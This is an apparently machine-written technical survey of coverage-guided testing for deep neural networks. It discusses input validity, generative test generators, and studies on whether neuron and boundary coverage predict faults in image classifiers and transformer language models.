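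Across eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria, a generator's invalid images covered at least as much as its valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of these comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 59%, and it differs greatly between the other two generators, at 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. The sets of valid and invalid images also differed in size, and a larger set tends to cover more.

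A search that rewards new states has a reason to leave the valid inputs behind. Suppose a neuron receives the four corner pixels of a digit image and has the activation

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1).

The corners of MNIST images are black, so this neuron is inactive on every ordinary digit. If the search brightens the whole background to 0.4, the activation becomes 0.6, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 rises. Changing the shape of a centred digit would not have this effect. The TensorFuzz limit of 0.4 per pixel would allow the brighter background.

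Boundary coverage rewards departures from the training data because it counts only activations outside the training range. Selecting for surprise can have a similar effect. The fuzzer in *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) keeps an altered image in its queue if the image is more surprising than its parent, so successive descendants move steadily away from the training data. Riccio and Tonella also cite evidence that raising neuron coverage can make images less natural, which Harel-Canada and colleagues examined in detail.

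### Limits on the size of a change

The simplest remedy is to keep each altered image close to its seed. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the average distance between seeds and altered images as one way researchers assess validity, along with human inspection. DLFuzz makes very small changes, and at least 96% of its images were valid on each of the three collections. DeepXplore makes larger changes, and a smaller share of its images were valid.

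The limit has to apply to the total change, as it does in TensorFuzz, because small steps add up. Even a strict total limit does not guarantee that an input keeps its label, since half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers no longer looked like a 5 to the assessors. Some of the seeds may already have been hard to read, because house numbers are small, blurred and often surrounded by other digits. Showing people the unaltered seeds would help to separate this problem from the effect of DLFuzz's changes.

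A tight limit also excludes many useful tests. Fog, rain and a change in lighting alter nearly every pixel but can leave a traffic sign readable, so Vekariya and colleagues drop pixel limits and use changes that imitate weather, blur and camera faults. Their fuzzer records an error whenever the network no longer gives an altered image its seed's label, and it produced 1,539,109 errors on four collections. Looking at each image for two seconds would take about 855 hours. The paper shows examples that people can still read but does not report how many of the images are valid, although the accompanying data include a validity assessment.

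Retraining on these images raised average accuracy from 2.8% to 80.4% on altered images from other runs. This does not show whether the images were valid, because both retraining and scoring treated the seed's label as correct. If fog had completely hidden a sign, a network that still returned the seed's label would have been marked correct. It could have learned that label from other details in the picture, since the runs started from the same set of seeds.

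### Validity as part of the search

Dola and colleagues put their validator inside the DeepXplore search. The program maximises

obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ × p(x),

where obj₁ is DeepXplore's usual objective and p(x) is the VAE's estimate of how likely the image is. A larger λ keeps the search closer to the training data. The program saves an image only if the networks disagree on it and p(x) is above the threshold.

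From the same 200 seeds, this search found 5.6 times as many accepted images as DeepXplore alone for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per accepted image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. For all eight networks, its neuron coverage was at least as high as that of DeepXplore's accepted images, so a search can reach high coverage without using images that the validator rejects.

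However, the search and the evaluation used the same VAE. The experiment shows that the program can generate inputs that the VAE classifies as valid, but the VAE's classifications often differed from people's in Riccio and Tonella's study. A search that avoids every grey background would also exclude many readable tests.

### Generators that alter a learned representation

Sinvad avoids strange pixels by altering the short list of numbers from which a generative model builds an image. Changing one number may make a digit thicker or more slanted, and the result usually still looks like a digit. But gradually changing these numbers can also turn a 5 into a 6. A search for any change in the network's answer will often find such images first, because a good network changes its answer when the digit changes.

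Feature Perturbations alters values inside the generative model but keeps them within the range that occurred in training. Sinvad has no such limit, and Riccio and Tonella think this may explain its worse results on house numbers and ImageNet.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generative model: VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. They used the same search with each so that differences between search methods would not affect the comparison. A GAN learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

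The search began with up to 100 correctly classified images per model and task. At each step it kept the images for which the classifier's probability for the intended label was closest to that for the next most likely label. It then combined and altered their lists of numbers, keeping the numbers within the range seen in training. It stopped when the classifier first gave a wrong label. Two people judged each resulting image, and 364 took part in total.

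The table shows how many of the reported errors, with the larger of two step sizes, were valid images that kept the intended label:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

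Altogether, 363 of 1,104 reported errors (33%) met both conditions. Images on which the assessors disagreed count as failures here, so these figures are stricter than Riccio and Tonella's. The diffusion model did best on the more complex pictures and worst on digits. By Maryam and colleagues' own counts, it preserved 37 labels on CIFAR-10 and the GAN preserved 5, a factor of about seven, although they state a factor of up to 32.

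Diffusion models are also slow. In the longest runs, the search generates 25 images in each of 250 rounds, or 6,250 images. Generating them one at a time at the reported speeds for MNIST takes under two seconds with the VAE and about an hour and 40 minutes with the diffusion model.

Later work tries to control these models more closely. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) restricts how far the numbers may vary. On MNIST, two people judged the images and accepted 44% (11 of 25) without the restriction and 80% at the best setting. With so few images and judges, the size of the improvement is uncertain. A version that adapted the restriction to each seed needed about 11 seeds per accepted case (161 seeds for 15 cases), compared with 42 without any restriction.

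*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network to a diffusion model and retrains it for each test until the finished image makes the classifier fail. It reports 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators found, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. Greater realism removes distortions that make a failure hard to interpret, but a photorealistic image can still show an object that doesn't match its label.

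### When an invalid input still reveals a fault

Invalid inputs are not always useless. A program should not crash on an image just because nobody can read it, and an attacker can send a network whatever image they like. Whether an invalid input counts as evidence depends on the check:

| Check | Does it need a valid input? | Does it need the seed's correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or non-finite value | No | No |
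| Same result from old and new code | No | No |
| Model against its quantised copy | Only to call the difference an error | No |
| Two separately trained models | Yes | No |
| Same label before and after a change | Yes | Yes |
| Output against the seed's label | Yes | Yes |

The first two checks apply to every input the software accepts, so a loss of "not a number" on random noise reveals a real numerical fault, though it may matter little if the program never receives such noise. For the last three checks, if an image is unreadable, it is unclear what the network should have answered.

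Some security tests still need a correct label. Riccio and Tonella consider small pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, but an attacker who wants to get a malicious app past a classifier has to keep it malicious, as DeepXplore's alterations did. Otherwise, the label "harmless" would be correct.

A car's network that reads a meaningless image as a stop sign has a different kind of weakness. It should have given no answer, but most classifiers have no way to refuse. Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the network to return an error for unfamiliar inputs. Testers would then test the network with valid images and the detector with a wider range that includes invalid ones. The detector would have to be much better than the validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, which rejected 13% and 26% of the images that people could read.

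## Whether reaching new states finds more faults

The case for activation feedback rests on three premises:

- Faults lie in internal states that ordinary tests do not reach.
- The coverage criterion distinguishes these states from harmless ones.
- A search guided by coverage reaches them more often than a search without it.

The program that misbehaves only on the value deadbeef satisfies all three premises, because branch coverage guides the fuzzer step by step to a bug that random inputs almost never reach. In a network, each premise can fail separately. Faults may also be common in familiar states, the criterion may reward harmless differences, or another search may find the same faults sooner.

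Most experiments on this question count adversarial examples as faults. A program can generate thousands of them, and each one's intended label comes from its seed.

### Where faults lie

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that the reasoning behind code coverage doesn't carry over to neural networks because they differ too much from written programs. When they divided a network's possible states the way coverage criteria do, they found adversarial examples throughout the space, while natural inputs were very sparse.

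Natural inputs cover only a small fraction of the possible activation patterns. Forty neurons that can each be on or off have about 1.1 trillion patterns, and the 60,000 training images of MNIST can produce at most 60,000 of them. Nearly every possible pattern is therefore absent from the training set, whether or not the network makes an error when it occurs.

One part of the divided space can also contain both inputs that the network labels correctly and inputs that it mislabels. Suppose a tester divides a neuron's range from 0 to 1 into four equal sections, and the network mislabels images whose activation lies between 0.58 and 0.62. An image at 0.55 covers the section from 0.5 to 0.75 and gets the correct label. A search guided by multisection coverage then gains no coverage by returning to that section for this neuron, although the fault lies in it.

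A weaker version of the premise has some support. Cheng and colleagues' digit classifier mislabelled 10.7% of the test images that produced a new activation pattern, but only 0.4% of the others. A tester who checked the images with new patterns first would therefore find mistakes much faster than one who chose images at random. However, these were ordinary test images. A fuzzer alters images to produce new states, and an alteration can change the state without making the image harder to classify.

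### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

If neuron coverage identifies faulty states, raising it should produce more errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this on eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that steer a car.

They started from the Carlini and Wagner attack and from projected gradient descent, another standard attack, which changes an image in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping the change to every pixel within a fixed limit. To raise coverage as well, the researchers added a term to each attack. With this term, the Carlini and Wagner attack minimises

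α × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ × (sum over layers l of D(aₗ(x + δ), U)).

Here x is the image and δ is the change to it. L is low when the network mislabels the altered image, and α sets the weight of L. ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. D measures how far a layer's activations aₗ are from U, the state in which all the layer's neurons are equally active. If one of four neurons supplies 70% of a layer's total activation and the others supply 10% each, D is about 0.45. If each supplies 25%, D is 0. Lowering D therefore spreads activity to neurons that were inactive.

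Harel-Canada and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 100,000, along with the strength of the attack and the layer it targeted. This gave 2,095 test sets of 100 images, each with all classes equally represented before the attack. They scaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, then measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value. In the smallest digit classifier, for example, it rose from 61.2% to about 75%. At a threshold of 0.75, however, the coverage of one driving network fell by 16% on average.

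The researchers then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations, weak or strong |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance among predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

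### Effects on errors, naturalness and balance

The study counts an altered image as a defect if the network gets it wrong. For the driving networks, the researchers divided the steering angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted an image as a defect if the network's output fell in the wrong interval.

Both strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and defects came from one digit classifier under the Carlini and Wagner attack. ResNet56, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, had five moderate ones, between 0.52 and 0.59. Only one correlation was strongly negative, and the averages over all networks were mostly close to zero. These results are good evidence that neuron coverage does not reliably predict defects, but weaker evidence for the paper abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to fewer defects.

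The attacks succeeded less often as λ rose, averaging 65% with λ at 0, 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. But a larger λ also makes the search put less weight on causing an error, and any other heavily weighted goal, such as making the image brighter, might lower the success rate in the same way. To show that coverage itself does harm, an experiment would need to compare it with such an unrelated goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that their result concerns a lack of correlation, not causation, and that they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

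They measured naturalness with two automatic scores from research on image generators. They left out the digit classifiers because the scores are designed for natural images. The Inception Score is high if a separate network recognises one clear object in each image and many kinds of object across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far the features of the altered images are from those of the originals, so a lower value means more natural images.

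The distance rose with coverage in 24 of 32 cases, and the Inception Score fell in 20 of 32. One test set had 29% neuron coverage and a distance of 0.10, while another had 33% coverage and a distance of 2.96 and looked clearly more distorted. More than half of the correlations for projected gradient descent were not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the attack's strict limit on pixel changes, which leaves little variation in naturalness to measure.

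They also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the resulting driving scenes kept their original steering angles as labels, even though the images were completely white and nobody could work out the correct angle from them.

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured balance with a score from ecology that is 1 if a network predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same class. In one test they used 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, that a classifier had labelled correctly. After they altered the images to raise neuron coverage by about 40%, to 34%, the classifier labelled 45% of them as 8. Ordinary images of an 8 activate more of this network's neurons than images of most other digits, and images of a 6, 1 or 9 activate few. Making an image resemble an 8 to the network is therefore an easy way to raise coverage. The published balance score of 0.26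 for this test must be a mistake, because the score cannot fall below about 0.30 when one class receives 45% of the predictions.

The correlations do not show that such a skew is typical. Balance rose with coverage in 39 configurations and fell or stayed level in 21. It may have risen partly because an unsuccessful attack leaves the predicted label unchanged. Every test set started out balanced, so a high λ that made the attacks fail would also have kept the predictions balanced.

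Harel-Canada and colleagues also object to neuron coverage as a goal. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. An image with both a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, so adding an image of a stop sign on an empty road doesn't increase neuron coverage, even though the car has to handle both scenes. Criteria that count combinations of neurons would distinguish the two scenes, but they would still assume that each neuron detects one specific kind of thing. Visualizations of what most strongly activates a neuron suggest that this assumption is wrong, since one neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

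### Searching with and without coverage

Even a poor indicator of faults could help a search find more of them. The evidence from the early tools is mixed. DeepHunter, guided by neuron coverage, found more than five times as many errors as random testing. But DeepXplore found fewer disagreements when it used its coverage term than when it didn't, and the random baselines for TensorFuzz may not have accumulated changes as the fuzzer did.

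Li and colleagues suggest that much of the success credited to coverage came from searching directly for adversarial examples. DeepXplore and DLFuzz optimize for both coverage and adversarial examples, so they could find many errors even if the coverage term contributed nothing.

Shenao Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that built GRIST, compared a coverage-driven search with gradient attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. The gradient attacks uncovered more defects and were better for retraining the networks to be more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. They confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective.

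However, retraining on images from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found. Shenao Yan's group thought this was because the coverage-driven search could also use non-differentiable alterations. Yang's group restricted that search to differentiable alterations, and retraining still did not repair the defects. A tester might therefore have reason to use both kinds of search. The comparison also does not show how much of the coverage-driven search's success came from coverage, because the two searches differ in more than the feedback they receive.

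*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports several thousand errors in a network that detects people in crowds, but no evidence that the coverage criteria helped make it more robust. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues found that a measure of image diversity predicted how many faults a test set revealed far better than coverage criteria did.

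### Coverage in transformer language models

All these studies tested image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied coverage criteria to six transformer language models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Four of the tasks were classification: sorting news, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

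A transformer produces activations for each token in a text. Ren and colleagues treated the outputs of each layer's two main components as neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens. Averaging makes the calculation manageable but can hide unusual behaviour at a single token. In a text of twenty tokens, a neuron with an activation of 10 at one token and 0 at the rest has the same average as a neuron with an activation of 0.5 at every token.

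The models were too large for several criteria. Sign-sign coverage checks the neurons for every ordered pair of tests, which is about 25 million pairs for 5,000 tests. Other criteria count all combinations within a layer, or all paths through several layers, and these numbers grow exponentially. Even Neural Coverage needs a covariance table for each layer, with 16 million entries for a layer of 4,000 neurons.

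Ren and colleagues kept seven criteria: neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, boundary coverage with upper boundaries only, two versions of Neural Coverage, and causality-aware coverage, which counts the connections between neurons that statistical tests on the test set can detect. With different thresholds and numbers of sections, these criteria give eleven settings, or 33 configurations across the three main types of transformer.

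### Erroneous and merely noisy texts

Earlier studies often supported a criterion by showing that adversarial examples raise its score. Any set of new inputs might raise it too, so Ren and colleagues added a control. They took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one with alterations that changed the model's answer and one with similar alterations that did not. For instance, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" in a question changed the answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not.

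These are the increases in coverage for GPT-2 and LLaMA when each altered set joined the original texts, in percentage points:

| Criterion | Noisy texts | Erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Erroneous texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 points, but harmless noise raised it almost as much, by 21.6. Over all 33 configurations, Ren and colleagues report that erroneous texts had an average advantage over noisy texts of 0.32 percentage points in their summary and 0.28 in the running text, while the differences in their table average 0.23. In the same table, noisy texts produced about 95% of the total increase that erroneous texts did.

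The advantage was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, so the criteria seem to respond to something related to errors. But the advantage is too small to help a tester, who cannot tell how much of a rise in coverage comes from errors. Seven configurations showed no measurable difference, mostly because the original texts had already brought coverage close to its maximum. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, those texts activated every neuron in BERT.

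### Variety and balance in sets of texts

The criteria were better at recognising varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. They expected the originals to score highest, followed by a large set of altered copies and then a smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations for the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 in the tables for translation and summarisation. These add up to 44 of 55, although the paper gives the total as 44 of 56. Most of the exceptions involved Neural Coverage or low thresholds.

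Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite with images, where noisy copies added more multisection and boundary coverage than different pictures did. The type of noise may explain the difference. White noise changes every pixel of an image, while a few misspelled words leave most of a text unchanged, and averaging over the tokens further weakens the effect of the misspellings. Yuan and colleagues also measured how much coverage each set added to that of the training data, whereas Ren and colleagues compared the sets' own scores.

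The test of class balance compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For LLaMA, adding 2,500 more texts of the same class raised boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 texts of a second class raised it to 45.0%.

This is consistent with the digit classifier labelling 45% of the altered images as 8. A varied set of real inputs tends to have high coverage, but a search can also reach high coverage by making many images resemble the same digit. Coverage is therefore more reliable as a way to compare sets of real inputs than as a goal for generating new ones. To check class balance, a tester can count the labels, or the model's predictions if there are no labels, without recording activations.

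### Generating texts with coverage as a guide

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. It replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. It does not swap words, because that would turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man". The fuzzer starts from 1,000 texts and stops after generating 10,000 new ones. It reports a new text if the model's answer is wrong. If the answer is still right but coverage has risen, the fuzzer keeps the text to alter it further.

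| Guide | Adversarial texts among 10,000 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 | Not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Upper boundaries only | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

With guidance, the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, and their number rose by 29%. The paper's abstract reports 4.56% more adversarial texts, which is correct if it means percentage points. The introduction reports 3.35%, which doesn't match anything in the results.

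Neuron coverage alone added only 15 adversarial texts. If the texts were independent, even a gap of about 50 could easily occur by chance. The other gains are too large to be explained by chance, but coverage may not have caused them. Random alteration apparently changed only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer also changed texts it had already altered. As changes accumulate, the model becomes more likely to change its answer, and the text becomes more likely to lose its original meaning. Comparing the guided fuzzer with a version that kept altered texts at random would show how much coverage contributes. Ren and colleagues do not report how many of the adversarial texts still deserved their original labels.

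The result for all three criteria together is also puzzling. Ren and colleagues attribute it to each criterion capturing a different aspect of the model's behaviour. But under the usual definition, any text that crosses a new upper boundary also raises boundary coverage, so the criterion that counts only upper boundaries adds nothing to the combination. That leaves neuron coverage as the only addition to boundary coverage, and it had almost no effect by itself.

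The comparison also gives each method the same number of texts, not the same amount of time. Random alteration would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 adversarial ones at its usual rate, so guidance saves time only if it adds less than 29% to the time per text. If the published times cover whole runs, random alteration should take no longer than the 97 seconds for neuron coverage, since it does the same work except for calculating coverage. In 265 seconds it could then generate at least 27,000 texts, about 4,300 of them adversarial, although some might be duplicates.

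For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random alteration, by 7.56% to 7.94% when a single criterion guided the alteration, and by 10.65% when all three did. The guided runs took between 36 minutes and a little over two hours.

The method needs a model's activations, so Ren and colleagues could test only models with public weights. The models were also old by 2026. Five of the six date from 2018 or 2019, and LLaMA, the largest and newest, dates from 2023. For classification, the researchers trained the models on one task at a time and cut the texts off at 128 or 256 tokens, conditions very different from the long conversations and computer tasks of current models. The results were similar from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion, so somewhat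 larger models would plausibly give similar results on the same tasks. The results are only weak evidence about newer kinds of failure, such as prompt injection, in which instructions placed in the input take control of the model. Ren and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Faults other than adversarial examples

In their review of Neural Coverage, Kim and colleagues question the use of adversarial examples to judge coverage criteria. Developers also count mistakes in a model's code and badly chosen training settings as faults. An ordinary image that a network gets wrong is also a failure, and an adversarial attack may never produce it. Kim and colleagues know of hardly any studies that evaluate coverage criteria on faults other than adversarial examples. This gap limits what can be concluded from the negative results of Harel-Canada and Ren as much as from earlier claims that coverage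 criteria were useful because adversarial examples raised coverage scores.

They also object to treating coverage as a measure of fault detection. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a large set of routine tests that all pass. Similarly, a set of only adversarial images may reveal many errors while leaving most normal behaviour untested, so a good criterion need not score it higher than ordinary test images. Yet Kim and colleagues also say that a coverage criterion is mainly meant to ensure that tests detect most of the faults that would otherwise appear in use. A useful criterion can therefore give a low score to one set that reveals faults, but its scores need some overall connection with fault detection.

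Kim and colleagues' experiment concerns an assumption that Yuan and colleagues made when evaluating Neural Coverage. They had used adversarial methods to alter 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers. They reasoned that these images should score lower than the full test set of 10,000, because the full set is larger and contains real errors. Only Neural Coverage gave this order. Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images lie closer to the point at which the network changes its answer, so they may be good at revealing faults that appear when developers retrain it.

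To test whether reaching new states finds more faults, the researchers used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes, to make 101 faulty versions, or mutants, of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A test set kills a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants, and a set of altered images with unchanged answers killed 46.

This result casts doubt on the assumption that the altered images must be the weaker test. It does not show that they are stronger, because a difference of two mutants out of 101 could easily be chance. It also does not show that any coverage criterion predicts how many mutants a test set will kill. If the difference were real, it would favour the older criteria, which, unlike Neural Coverage, had not ranked the ordinary test set above the altered images.

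Comparing criteria in theory also does not show whether reaching new states finds more faults. One criterion subsumes another if every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues expect that most criteria for neural networks do not subsume one another. Even when one does, the stricter criterion is not guaranteed to find more faults.

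They therefore propose comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, preferably real ones made by developers. No comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, so seeded faults would have to be used for now. They also suggest building a series of test sets, each containing all the tests in the previous one, and measuring how strongly a criterion responds as the sets become better at revealing faults. This works only if adding tests cannot lower a criterion's score, which excludes Neural Coverage.

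Such a series would need a control like the noisy texts. Each set is larger than the last, so even a criterion that only counted tests would rise at every step. The control could be a second series that adds the same number of tests at each step but reveals no further faults. A useful criterion would rise clearly more in the first series than in the second.

Another proposal is to build each criterion into a test generator and count the useful faults it finds. Yuan and colleagues had already run such an experiment, which Kim and colleagues consider well designed. To show that coverage feedback is worth its overhead, the experiment would also have to include the same generator without the feedback, running for the same length of time and allowed to keep altering its own inputs.
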